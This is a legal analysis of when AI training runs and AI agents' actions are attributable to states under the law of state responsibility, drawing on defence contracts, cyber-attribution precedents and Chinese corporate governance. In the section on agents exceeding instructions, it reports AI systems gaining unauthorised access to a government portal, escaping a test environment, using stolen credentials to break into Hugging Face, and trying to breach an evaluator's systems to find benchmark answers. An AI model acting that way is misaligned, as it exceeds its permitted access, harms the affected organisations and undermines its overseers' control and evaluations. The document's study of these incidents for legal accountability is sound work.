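Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, is a less simple case. The Department of Energy owns the site, but a company called Triad National Security operates it and employs the scientists. Triad's members are two university systems and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation. By tradition, the government decides what such a laboratory should do and the contractor decides how. If the department asked for a model that predicts how plutonium ages, Triad could say that the size of the training run was a question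 of "how". That defence would be weak in practice, because a run above the threshold would occupy a government supercomputer for a long time, and officials who kept allocating the machine to it would struggle to claim they had no control. The defence would be stronger for research the laboratory chose itself, on which American weapons laboratories may spend a small part of their budget.

A claimant might also invoke Article 5. The federal procurement rules have long described contractors of this type as operating a laboratory on the government's behalf, which is closer to a formal grant of authority than an ordinary defence contract is. The claimant would still have to show that the training itself was a governmental activity.

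In the Manhattan Project, the US Army directed the work and industrial companies ran much of it. DuPont operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and Tennessee Eastman ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge. If a government organised AI training this way, with officials setting the specifications and deciding when each run began, each run would arguably be an act of the government agency in charge. The complaining state might then not need to attribute the companies' conduct to the government.

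The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has some of these features. An executive order of November 2025 directed the department to build a platform for training scientific AI models with federal data and the national laboratories' computers. The department then signed agreements with two dozen organisations, including leading AI developers. A training run that the department commissions on the platform could count as state conduct, but a cooperation agreement would not by itself make a partner's separate commercial run count too.

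### Defence contracts with frontier labs

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", according to contract documents described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle 2026). Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that the terms had engineers "working in lockstep" with the department.

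Close cooperation is weaker evidence of control than it seems, as the ruling on the contras showed. The agreements also concern military prototypes, and do not show that officials decided how the companies trained the general models those prototypes depend on.

A contract term could come closer to an instruction. One of the released documents contains a request for OpenAI to supply a special version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would rarely refuse a military request. OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the signed contract omits it. The Pentagon's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, as Biddle (2026) recounts in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. If OpenAI had accepted the term and retrained a model to satisfy it, the retraining would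 have been conduct on the state's instructions. That conduct would matter under the invented treaty only if the retraining itself exceeded the threshold.

### Can a supplier that refuses terms be under control?

Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with its Claude models, including versions made for national security users, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

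On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic still refused to lift them. The president then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it.

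The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. The district court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

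The company's refusal matters most for attribution because it is strong evidence against complete dependence, much like the strategic disagreements between Serbia and the Bosnian Serb army. The Pentagon also responded partly as a dissatisfied customer would. It cancelled its contracts and, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, prepared to move its classified work to other suppliers. A government that controlled the company could have ordered it to change the terms.

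But the dispute was about how the military could use finished models, so Anthropic's refusal does not settle who controlled their training. Anthropic might have rejected the Pentagon's terms of use and still trained a particular model to the Pentagon's specification, in which case Article 8 would apply to that model's training.

The court record also shows that control passes from the company to the state on delivery. Once Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users ask it, and the restrictions on use are purely contractual. The military's use of the model is therefore the military's own conduct. Before delivery, the department and cloud providers test each new model, and Anthropic's only part in the testing is to respond to feedback and requests. Because the department is testing a finished product before accepting it, this testing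 does not amount to control over how Anthropic made the model.

The threats make it harder to tell a contract from an order. An order under the Defense Production Act to train a specified model would leave a company little choice, and the resulting run would be a clear case of state conduct under Article 8. Hegseth threatened only to compel the supply of Claude, and Anthropic did not give in, so the episode is evidence of pressure but not of control. If another lab started a training run because it feared the same treatment, a claimant could argue that a formally voluntary contract was really an order. The claimant would need evidence that officials had demanded the run, because a general fear of offending the government, like a slogan about leading the world in AI, is not specific enough.

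### What C's contract would have to say

If the defence ministry only bought access to a model that C was already training for its other customers, the training run would be C's conduct, even if the ministry's payments helped finance it.

The result would probably change if the contract required C to train a new model of a stated size, above the threshold, and deliver it to the ministry, because C would then be doing what the ministry had asked for. C's freedom to turn the contract down should not matter. The International Law Commission explains that Article 8 covers private people whom a state recruits as "auxiliaries" while they remain outside its official structure, and its examples include volunteers. The CIA's paid agents in Nicaragua were in much the same position.

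Under this reading, only the conduct that a ministry specified would be attributable to the state, so an arms manufacturer would not become a state agent in everything it does. If a treaty prohibited states from making a certain missile and a ministry ordered one from a private factory, the production would be attributable to the state, but the factory's tax fraud would not.

Many contracts would fall between these cases because they specify a result, such as a model that can find flaws in enemy software. As with the minister's vague order to A, much would depend on whether officials knew that C could meet the specification only by crossing the threshold. The technical proposal in C's bid might be evidence that they knew, especially if it estimated the computation needed.

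Any power the ministry had to halt the run could also matter. Government customers can have such a power, as when the American nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders to Anthropic in March 2026. If C's ministry never considered using it, the power would be weak evidence of control. But if officials used it to decide at each stage whether the run continued, a claimant could argue, as in A's case, that they had effective control even though the contract left the size of the run to C.

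C might also be a subcontractor. Anthropic supplied some of its models through a larger defence contractor, and a ministry could buy C's work the same way. The complaining state would then have to trace the specification for the run back to the ministry, just as it might have to trace an order to A back through the fund.

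## How have states treated hackers who work for governments?

State hacking is the closest existing practice to a secret AI project, because governments usually try to hide their ties to the hackers, who may work for a technology company that also has ordinary commercial customers. Developer C, by contrast, has a written contract with the defence ministry. Governments have publicly accused one another of state hacking since the early 2010s, so there is a record of how accusing governments describe such companies. No international court has yet decided a dispute about a cyber operation.

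The comparison between hacking and AI development is imperfect because victims of hacking often struggle to find out who did it, whereas a training run above 10^27 operations needs a very large data centre, which is harder to hide. With AI, the main difficulty is more likely to be showing who was behind the company.

### What states say the law is

By 2025, 33 states, the African Union and the European Union had published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. CCDCOE's *Attribution* and *State responsibility*, two collections from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Tallinn, include many of these positions. Most of the governments quoted there agree that the general attribution rules apply. Finland reasons that states have made no special rules for cyberspace, so the normal ones still apply. The African Union agrees,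 "subject to the emergence of specific rules of attribution". Russia, by contrast, says the subject needs further study and wants a binding rule that accusers must substantiate their claims.

Brazil, the Netherlands, Norway, Ireland and Austria refer to effective control, the International Court of Justice's strict test. Brazil adds that the difficulty of tracing hackers is no reason to relax the test. The Dutch government calls the threshold high and says giving money to a group does not meet it. Norway regards the difficulty of proving a state's role as a problem of evidence, not a sign that the law is unclear.

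Germany does not use the phrase, but its position is similar. It requires control over "a specific cyber operation or set of cyber operations", but does not require the state to have insight into every technical detail. Both points would help a claimant in an AI case, because officials can control a training run without understanding the engineering, and a claimant could argue that several runs in one programme were a single "set".

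The United States and Britain are less precise. In a 2012 statement, the United States referred to "a sufficient degree of control", and in a 2022 statement Britain referred to "the requisite degree of direction or control". Neither government explained how much control that is, so both can still argue for a looser test.

### A special test for cyberspace?

The best-known unofficial restatement of the law in this area is *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of international lawyers wrote at the Tallinn centre's invitation. It does not bind states, and its attribution rules largely follow the Articles. Rule 15 covers state organs and bodies with governmental authority, and Rule 17 covers everyone else. In the manual's example of effective control, which Chen and colleagues repeat, a state secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a widely used program, oversees the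 work and makes sure the program reaches its targets.

Chen and colleagues, in their Sino-European report, treat effective control as the majority position, which they say requires the state to control the operation from start to finish and keep the power to stop it. They also consider whether overall control, the Yugoslavia tribunal's looser test, would suit cyberspace better, since a state can deliberately keep its involvement just below the effective control threshold. They think overall control may emerge as a special rule for cyber operations if state practice and legal opinion come to support it, but that it is too early to conclude this has happened.

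They also doubt it would solve the problem. The tribunal devised the test for organised armed groups, and many hacker groups are too loose to qualify. Some help a government because they share its aims, without anyone coordinating them. The objection about organisation applies less to AI developers, which have managers, budgets and staff, although they are not armed groups either.

Some lawyers have proposed attributing hackers' conduct to a state that has "soft control" over them, meaning influence that falls short of command. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, sets out the main argument for this lower threshold. The existing tests date from a time when proxies fought with tanks and guns, which mostly only states could provide, whereas hackers can buy their tools cheaply without a state's help. But that argument can also support the opposite conclusion, because a group that does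 not need a state's help is harder to describe as the state's agent.

Frontier AI is more like the tanks than the hacking tools, because a developer needs a great many advanced chips to cross the invented treaty's threshold. A government that allocates those chips has a real means of controlling the developer, so the case for a special test is weaker for AI than for hacking. Chatham House itself expects any change to the rules to take years, and thinks that states which benefit from the current difficulty of attribution would oppose it.

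### Park Jin Hyok

In September 2018, American prosecutors unsealed charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, Park belonged to a team that damaged thousands of computers at Sony Pictures in 2014, stole $81 million from Bangladesh Bank in 2016 and created the WannaCry ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. Park worked for Chosun Expo, which prosecutors called a front company affiliated with a unit of North Korean military intelligence. His group also did programming for paying clients abroad.

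An FBI agent's affidavit of 172 pages set out the evidence. Most of it connected Park to the hacks. The evidence about the government was thinner, as Mikanagi and Mačák, in *Attribution of Cyber Operations*, explain:

- A North Korean government representative had used one of the hackers' email accounts for official business.
- A political attaché monitored Chosun Expo's staff in China, who sent most of their pay to the government.
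- North Korea restricts internet access so tightly that extensive hacking from its addresses suggested official approval.

Mikanagi, a Japanese foreign ministry lawyer, and Mačák, an academic, assumed that all this was true and tested it against the Articles. They found no direct evidence that Park was part of a state organ, or that any law had given Chosun Expo public powers. Under Article 8, they found no specific instruction and nothing close to effective control, since approving the use of internet accounts does not amount to controlling what people do with them. The closest fit was "direction", because the attaché and the pay arrangement suggested that the staff were subordinate to the government, but they still wanted evidence that the government had led the steps taken in the hacks.

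A claimant might do better to argue that Chosun Expo was a de facto organ. If the company was a front with no independence, the claimant would not need to prove that the government gave an order. Its paying clients would be some evidence that it was independent, but weaker evidence if the government kept most of the proceeds.

The result is discouraging for claimants, because few governments have published so much detail about a hacking operation. But the FBI was building a criminal case against one man and did not need to prove that the hacks were North Korea's conduct. The White House had already blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, and its homeland security adviser said that the North Korean government had directed the attack. The same day, a British minister blamed only "North Korean actors". The later US sanctions on Chosun Expo did not require a finding under the Articles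 either.

### i-Soon

In February 2024, internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, appeared online. They mainly showed the company targeting foreign governments such as those of India, Taiwan and Mongolia, according to an AP story in Town and Country Today. In March 2025, the United States charged twelve Chinese nationals, including mercenary hackers, police officers and employees of a private hacking company (Tucker and Kang, 2025, *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*).

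The i-Soon indictment covers eight of the company's employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of that ministry and the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The company billed the bureaus between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. These are allegations, and all ten defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

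According to the i-Soon indictment, a Chinese government bureau sometimes asked the company for a hack. At other times i-Soon broke in on its own initiative and then sold the data to a bureau, or tried to. The prosecutors' headline described i-Soon as hacking at the direction of the Chinese government, but only the requested hacks are conduct on the state's instructions under Article 8. A hack done on the company's own initiative is not the state's conduct when it happens, even if the hackers had a government buyer in mind.

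The police officers' own conduct is easier to attribute to China. They are part of a state organ, so any official orders they gave were China's acts under Article 4. i-Soon also trained police employees to hack without its help, and any hacking they then did in their official capacity would be China's conduct too.

Article 5 might also cover i-Soon's work under some of its government contracts, if a contract can confer governmental authority. Chen and colleagues accept that it can, and give private firms hired for national cyber defence as an example. The ICRC's document on military contractors is stricter and requires a law or regulation. Even the broader reading would probably not cover hacks that i-Soon carried out before it had a customer.

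### Salt Typhoon

On 27 August 2025, CISA (2025), the American cyber defence agency, announced that American security agencies and their foreign partners had issued a warning about Chinese "state-sponsored" hackers. Security companies call some of the hackers' activity Salt Typhoon. Agencies from 13 countries signed the warning, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025). They said that the hackers had been active since at least 2021, and that data stolen from telecommunications, hotel and transport networks could help Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements.

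The agencies linked the operations to three companies: Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. They said all three supply cyber-related products and services to Chinese intelligence services, including units of the army and the Ministry of State Security. Britain's NCSC described the companies as part of a wider commercial ecosystem of security firms, data brokers and hackers for hire.

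For legal attribution, supplying an intelligence service is not the same as acting on its instructions. In describing the companies, the agencies did not identify an official who had ordered an intrusion or allege a breach of international law. They were writing mainly for engineers who needed to find and remove the intruders, so they may well have left out evidence they had.

### Why accusers avoid legal claims

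According to Chatham House, no state has explicitly connected a public accusation of hacking to a violation of international law. Britain came close in October 2018, when it accused Russian military intelligence of cyber attacks that violated international law, but it did not say which rule they broke. States more often use vaguer language. In March 2020, for example, Estonia's foreign minister told the UN Security Council that Russian attacks on Georgia were a "violation of stability in cyberspace", which is not a legal category.

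The high thresholds for attribution may help explain why governments have been reluctant to make legal claims, but they cannot be the only reason. Governments have also been reluctant when investigators identified the hackers as officers of Russia's military intelligence service. That service is a state organ, so Article 4 makes attribution straightforward in those cases.

Doubt about the primary rules probably matters more. Britain does not accept that a hack can breach a separate rule of sovereignty, while France and the Netherlands do, as Mikanagi and Mačák note. International law also has no general ban on spying in peacetime. An accuser in the Salt Typhoon case might therefore prove attribution and still have no clear breach to allege.

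Governments also have political reasons for caution. Chatham House mentions fear of retaliation, a shortage of evidence, and a wish to keep the rules ambiguous so that accusers can run their own cyber operations. A government can expel diplomats or impose many kinds of sanctions without showing that another state broke the law. In its position in CCDCOE's collection, Germany says that EU sanctions on a hacker do not in themselves mean that Germany has legally attributed the hacking to a state.

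Governments make their legal assessments in private, so we can't tell from the public record which reason matters most. But an accusation that avoids legal claims is poor evidence that the accusing state accepts a looser test as law. This may partly explain why overall control has not become a rule of customary international law for cyber operations.

The invented AI treaty would remove the doubt about the primary rule, but the political reasons would remain. A government with its own secret training runs might prefer to call a rival's developer "state-backed" and restrict its chip supply. A state that later brought a complaint could not use years of such labels as proof that the rival controlled the developer.

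### Contractors, freelancers and spies in AI

Suppose several ministries regularly buy advanced models, and B trains one above the threshold in the hope of selling it to them. Like i-Soon's speculative hacks, the training run is B's own conduct, even if no one else was likely to buy the model. It is less clear whose conduct the run is if a ministry has offered a reward for any model that meets a specification, and everyone knows that only a run above the threshold could produce one. B has promised nothing, but a claimant could argue that the ministry had recruited B to train the model.

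Spreading the purchases among many agencies would not protect the government, because international law treats the state as a unit. A claimant trying to show that B depends completely on the state could count all of B's government customers together, even if B had 43 of them, as i-Soon did. A claimant trying to show that the state instructed B would need an instruction from only one bureau, which could be a provincial one.

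A government may also tolerate private work by people it employs or hires. In an earlier American case, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, prosecutors alleged that two men worked with the security department of Guangdong province while also hacking for personal profit. An AI equivalent would be a lab that trains one model for the defence ministry and a second, larger one for itself, which officials knowingly tolerate. Chen and colleagues say clearly that tolerating hackers, harbouring them or giving them money or tools is not enough under Article 8, and the same would apply to the lab's training of the second model.

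The invented treaty has no duty of due diligence that would cover that run, and general international law may not supply one. Most states with published cyber positions accept a binding duty over hacking from their territory, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not regard it as customary international law, according to Chatham House.

Tasking by an intelligence service is the strongest of the three bases for attribution, because the service is a state organ and an officer's instruction counts even if no one else in government knows of it. The state would be in breach even if the ministry that deals with the treaty's inspectorate honestly believed that no run had taken place.

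But the training is the state's conduct only if it is part of the task the state assigned. If an officer asks B to hand over its users' messages or steal a competitor's model, B's compliance is the state's conduct, but it involves no training run. If the officer asks for a new model that can break into telephone networks, the request resembles the minister's vague order to A, and attributing the training to the state would depend largely on whether the officer knew how large a run it required.

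## What if the developer exceeds its instructions, or the state adopts the result?

Suppose the intelligence officer knows about the treaty and tells B to keep the training run below 10^27 operations, but B's engineers exceed that limit to get a better model. Whether the excess counts as the state's conduct depends on B's legal position. If B were a state organ, or a company using governmental authority, the state would be responsible despite the disobedience. If B is only a private company acting on instructions, the state has a good defence.

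### When officials disobey

Under Article 7, a state cannot escape responsibility on the ground that its officials disobeyed instructions. The International Law Commission takes its clearest statement of the rule from the *Caire* case. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national named Caire, failed, took him to the local barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted "under cover of their status as officers" and used means the state had given them. Mexico would have been responsible even if their superiors had forbidden their actions.

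Article 7 applies only to conduct in an official capacity. Some conduct is so far removed from an official's functions that the law treats it as private, and the test is whether the official acted with apparent authority. A claimant may be able to avoid this question if the conduct was systematic, because the state then knew or ought to have known of it and should have stepped in. The rule may be wider for soldiers in wartime. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a state responsible for "all acts" of its armed forces, and some commentators think this includes what soldiers do as private individuals, according to Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*

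If a ministry tells its own laboratory to stop at 5 × 10^26 operations and the staff continue to 2 × 10^27, the whole run is the state's conduct. The written limit is no defence, even if the minister believed that the staff had obeyed it.

An engineer who secretly used the ministry's computers to train a model for a private start-up would be a harder case. Like the Mexican officers, the engineer used means the state had provided, but did not pretend to be doing the ministry's work, which suggests the conduct was private. If managers noticed the training run and let it continue, however, the state would struggle to argue that the conduct was private.

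### When contractors disobey

Article 7 does not cover companies whose conduct could be attributed to the state only under Article 8. The Commission considers that a state giving lawful instructions to such a company does not generally take on the risk that the company will carry them out unlawfully. If it does, the test is whether the unauthorised conduct "was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it".

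The word "incidental" is confusing here because elsewhere in the same commentary the Commission excludes conduct "only incidentally or peripherally associated" with an operation if that conduct escaped the state's control. The two passages are compatible if the first refers to a way of carrying out the mission and the second to something that merely happened alongside it. For example, if a courier speeds while delivering a ministry's parcel, the speeding is part of how the courier makes the delivery, but robbing a shop on the way would be a separate act.

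Suppose C's contract requires a model that can find flaws in software and limits the training run to 8 × 10^26 operations. A separate, larger run for C's commercial customers would clearly go beyond the mission. The answer is less clear if C exceeds the limit while training the model the ministry ordered because it cannot otherwise meet the ministry's performance target. The complaining state would argue that the excess was part of the mission, since C was training the same model for the same customer and purpose. The ministry would reply that its limit kept the mission lawful and that C chose to ignore it.

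The ministry should probably win if the limit was genuine, because its case closely fits the Commission's general statement about lawful instructions. The limit would look like a pretence if officials knew that C could not meet the target within it, or if they had accepted earlier models without asking how C trained them. If officials had effective control of the run, C's breach of the limit would not prevent attribution.

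A written limit can therefore protect a government that hires a contractor but not one that uses its own laboratory. This gives governments a reason to move sensitive training to private firms, and to write limits into the contracts even if they don't expect the firms to respect them.

### When the AI system exceeds its instructions

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can also do things nobody asked for. If C lets agents manage its research, one of them might start a larger training run than any employee had approved.

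Gaeta, an international lawyer, argues that a weapon's autonomy makes no difference to attribution. She regards autonomous weapons as tools of whoever uses them, however unpredictable they are. She relies on Ago's view that attribution is a legal operation and does not require proof that a person caused the breach. On this view, if soldiers deploy a weapon as part of their work for the state, the attack is the state's act even when the weapon selects a target that nobody intended.

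Gaeta is responding to the legal scholar Bérénice Boutin, who starts from the premise that state responsibility depends on human conduct with a causal link to the breach. Where an operator can override a weapon, or a system only recommends targets, Boutin finds that link in the decision to deploy it. For a fully autonomous weapon that no operator can stop, she thinks the link may be too weak, and suggests treating the weapon itself as acting under the state's direction or control. Gaeta replies that if the decision to deploy is a sufficient link in the first two situations, it is hard to see why it is not sufficient in the third. Boutin's solution could also weaken a claim against the state, because it would bring the weapon under Article 8, where Article 7 does not apply. The state could then argue that its own weapon had gone beyond the mission.

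Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) agrees with Gaeta about causation but finds a deeper problem in the Articles' references to organs, entities and groups, all of which consist of people. On this view, Article 7 covers a commander who exceeds orders but not a machine that does. Some scholars would solve this by counting an AI system as an "organ" or "entity", but *Who Let the Bots Out* finds no basis for that in current law. It considers the existing rules adequate for today's systems, with a state's duty to prevent harm as a fallback.

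Gaeta's position seems better for any system that people choose to deploy. When a missile veers off course, the question of exceeded authority doesn't arise, because the state's conduct was firing the missile. The state may still argue that a genuine malfunction broke no rule, or plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control. Those arguments concern whether the state did wrong, not whether the act was its own. *Force majeure* is also unavailable to a state that assumed the risk, and a state that deployed a system it knew to be unpredictable may have assumed it.

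Other proposals are narrower. Nuno Marques, a law and cybersecurity researcher, wrote in March 2026 that a state that deploys AI cyber tools is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. The Articles don't make attribution depend on foreseeability, so that condition fits better in the primary rules. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* proposes treaty wording that would excuse a state if its system met a standard of human control when deployed and then acted outside its programmed limits. Under that wording, a state might not be responsible for such a system, even though it would be responsible for a soldier who disobeyed orders.

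If the company is private, treating the agent as a tool attributes the agent's act only to the company. The unapproved training run would be C's conduct, and the complaining state would still have to show that the run was incidental to a mission the ministry had given C.

### The agent incidents of 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent carrying out a health research task gained unauthorised access to the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public data, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). In July, OpenAI revealed that another of its systems had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, to find information it needed for a task (Tucker, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). LawAI's *How to Make an AI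 Deal With China* reports that 700 agents were involved in that attack. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests.

Nothing publicly known makes any of this the conduct of the United States. Both companies are private. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert finds no suggestion that Washington ordered the Medicare intrusion, and OpenAI apparently did not order it either. The companies' defence contracts do not change this unless they covered the work in question. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI ‘agent’ hacked Australian public health service website* (2026). The American debate that Tucker describes is about the companies' own liability.

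If an American agency had run the agent itself, that would be the most decisive additional fact. The intrusion would then be American conduct under Article 4, even if everyone at the agency disapproved of it. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* states that AI agents' actions "are not directly attributable to a state", which is too broad if it includes agents that a state organ deploys.

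Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, reported that a model it was testing had tried to breach the institute's own evaluation systems to find answers to an impossible benchmark (Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). The target was the British government's own infrastructure, so other states had little to complain about. If the model had got into an Australian server instead, Britain could not have avoided attribution by arguing that the test was meant to be contained.

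The United States would also be responsible if an official had told OpenAI to obtain the portal's non-public files. The intrusion would be harder to attribute if an official had only commissioned the health research. Australia could argue that the agent broke in to complete the task, so the intrusion was incidental to the mission. The United States could reply that it had given a lawful instruction and had not accepted the risk of unlawful methods. That reply would have been convincing in June 2026. It is arguably less convincing if an official commissions similar work now, after the companies' disclosures, without setting safeguards.

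Even with attribution settled, Australia would have to identify a rule that the intrusion broke, as accusers must in other hacking cases. Whether the United States should have done more to prevent the incidents is a separate question about its own conduct.

### Adoption after the event

Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for conduct that was not its own at the time, if and to the extent that it later acknowledges and adopts that conduct. The main example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, where militants took the staff hostage. The International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, but held Iran responsible for failing to prevent it or end it. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied. The Court held that from then on, the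 occupation and the detention of the hostages were acts of Iran.

The Court did not need to decide whether Khomeini's approval also made Iran responsible for the original seizure, because Iran was already responsible for its own failures in that period. Retroactivity mattered more in the *Lighthouses* arbitration of 1956, where Crete had begun to breach a lighthouse concession while it was an autonomous territory of the Ottoman Empire, before Greece acquired the island. The tribunal held Greece liable for the breach, partly because Greece had endorsed it "as if it had been a regular transaction" and continued it. The International Law Commission concludes that there is good reason to backdate an unequivocal and unqualified adoption, so that responsibility covers the whole of a continuing wrong. But one award about a change of sovereignty is weak support for a general rule.

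To adopt conduct, the state must identify it and make it its own, clearly and unequivocally. Approval alone is not enough, but the state can adopt conduct through actions as well as words. It can adopt some of the conduct and not the rest, and it can accept responsibility for something it had tried to prevent and deeply regrets. The conduct must breach the adopting state's own obligations, so it would not matter that the invented treaty never bound B.

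Article 11 can also help a claimant who suspects a secret order but cannot prove it. In 1960 a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires, and Israel later put him on trial. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called the captors a "volunteer group". The Commission says they may have been acting on Israel's instructions. It adds that when there is doubt about whether a state was behind conduct, the state's later adoption of that conduct can resolve it.

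### Praising, buying and seizing a model

Suppose B trains an unnotified model above the threshold on its own initiative. If the president calls it a national triumph, that is only praise. Even "we built this" is ambiguous, because "we" may mean the nation rather than the government. But if the president says the training was a government programme, a court could treat the statement as adoption, or as an admission that the government had directed the run from the start.

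It is less clear whether a state adopts a run by giving the inspectorate late notice of it. Reporting that a run took place acknowledges a fact, which is not enough for adoption. But the treaty requires a state to give notice only of its own training, so the complaining state could argue that filing the notice conceded that the run was the state's own. A careful government would say in the notice that it was giving the information voluntarily and did not accept that the run was its own.

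The ministry does not adopt the training by buying the model either, even if it knows that nobody notified the inspectorate. It is acquiring a product, and the purchase does not show that it regards B's earlier conduct as its own. Its later use of the model is state conduct, but the invented treaty does not restrict use.

Seizing the model is a stronger act. If soldiers take the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the army deploys the model, both the seizure and the deployment are acts of the state. Without some further statement or act, though, the government has probably not adopted the conduct that produced the model. The complaining state would compare the seizure and deployment with Khomeini's decision to keep the hostages, but Iran prolonged a wrong that was still going on, and a finished training run cannot be prolonged.

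A takeover during training could change the answer. Suppose B has used 6 × 10^26 operations when the government seizes its data centre and orders the staff to finish the model, which takes another 6 × 10^26. The second half is the state's conduct but is below the threshold by itself. If the state has also adopted the first half, with retroactive effect, it has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^27 operations and given no notice. The government could try to prevent this by declaring that it accepts responsibility only from the day of the takeover, since a state may adopt conduct in part. The complaining state would then have to argue from the treaty's wording that a government which knowingly completes a model above the threshold has trained that model, whoever began it.

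## How would the tests apply to Chinese AI developers?

Developer B has a party committee and a 1% state shareholder with a board seat. Large Chinese technology companies often have both, and foreign officials tend to cite these ties, along with China's intelligence law, as evidence that no Chinese company is truly private. For attribution, a tie matters only if it shows that the company depends completely on the state, gives the company governmental authority, or was used to instruct the company to carry out the act in question.

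### Party organisations

Article 18 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires companies to accommodate a party organisation and provide the "necessary conditions" for its activities. In "state-invested" companies, Article 170 also gives the party organisation a leading role and has it discuss significant matters of operation and management. A company is "state-invested" only if the state wholly owns it or controls it through its shares, so a 1% stake does not bring B under Article 170.

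The party's constitution makes a similar distinction. The English text (China Daily, 2023) requires any enterprise with at least three full party members to form a party organisation. In state-owned enterprises, leading party groups or committees "discuss and decide on major issues". In private companies, the party organisation's tasks are to carry out party policy, see that the company obeys the law, lead the trade union and promote the company's healthy development. None of these tasks gives it the power to decide which models the company trains.

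A claimant would probably rely on the chain of command instead. Lower party bodies may ask a higher body to reconsider a decision, but must carry it out if the higher body insists. Members swear to carry out the party's decisions and protect its secrets. A higher committee could therefore send B an order through its party secretary and expect the secretary to pursue it. But a duty to obey orders does not show that anyone gave one. The same constitution allows higher bodies to interfere in matters that belong to lower ones only in exceptional circumstances.

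Party organisations are very common in private companies. Kai von Carnap, a researcher at the University of Trier, cites an official count of 1.6 million by 2023. MacroPolo, a research group on the Chinese economy, found that they had spread furthest in large domestic companies, but that their effect on corporate strategy remained unclear. Ma (2024), in *"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*, treats them as a form of informal regulation. If that is right, it counts against attributing a company's conduct to the state, because a company that adjusts its behaviour to please a regulator is still acting for itself.

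The best quantitative evidence concerns company charters. In 2015 the party told state-owned enterprises to write its role into their charters. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) found that about 10% of listed state enterprises had not done so by 2018, while nearly 6% of listed private companies had adopted some of the provisions without being told to. Most of these private companies had politically connected directors or chief executives, according to *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

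These figures suggest that private companies had a real choice, and that some used it to advertise their loyalty. They are weaker evidence about how a company would respond to a direct order, since not amending a charter is much less risky than defying an official. The data also end in 2018, and *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses* (2025), a study by Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), finds that rules first aimed at state enterprises have increasingly affected private ones too.

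### Is the party part of the state?

If a minister orders B to train a model, the order is plainly the state's. An order from a party committee is harder to classify, because the party is not formally part of the Chinese state. China's state constitution describes party leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism, but does not list the party among government institutions such as the State Council and the courts.

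The complete dependence test does not help much, because it covers groups that a state uses as its instrument, and in China it is closer to the truth that the party uses the state. A claimant would do better to cite the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 4, which says that national law alone can be misleading where practice also determines a body's status and functions. Under the party constitution, only the Central Committee may decide major national policies. A body that makes the state's most important decisions is arguably a state organ, whatever national law calls it. Otherwise, a government could avoid responsibility by having its leaders sign orders as party officials.

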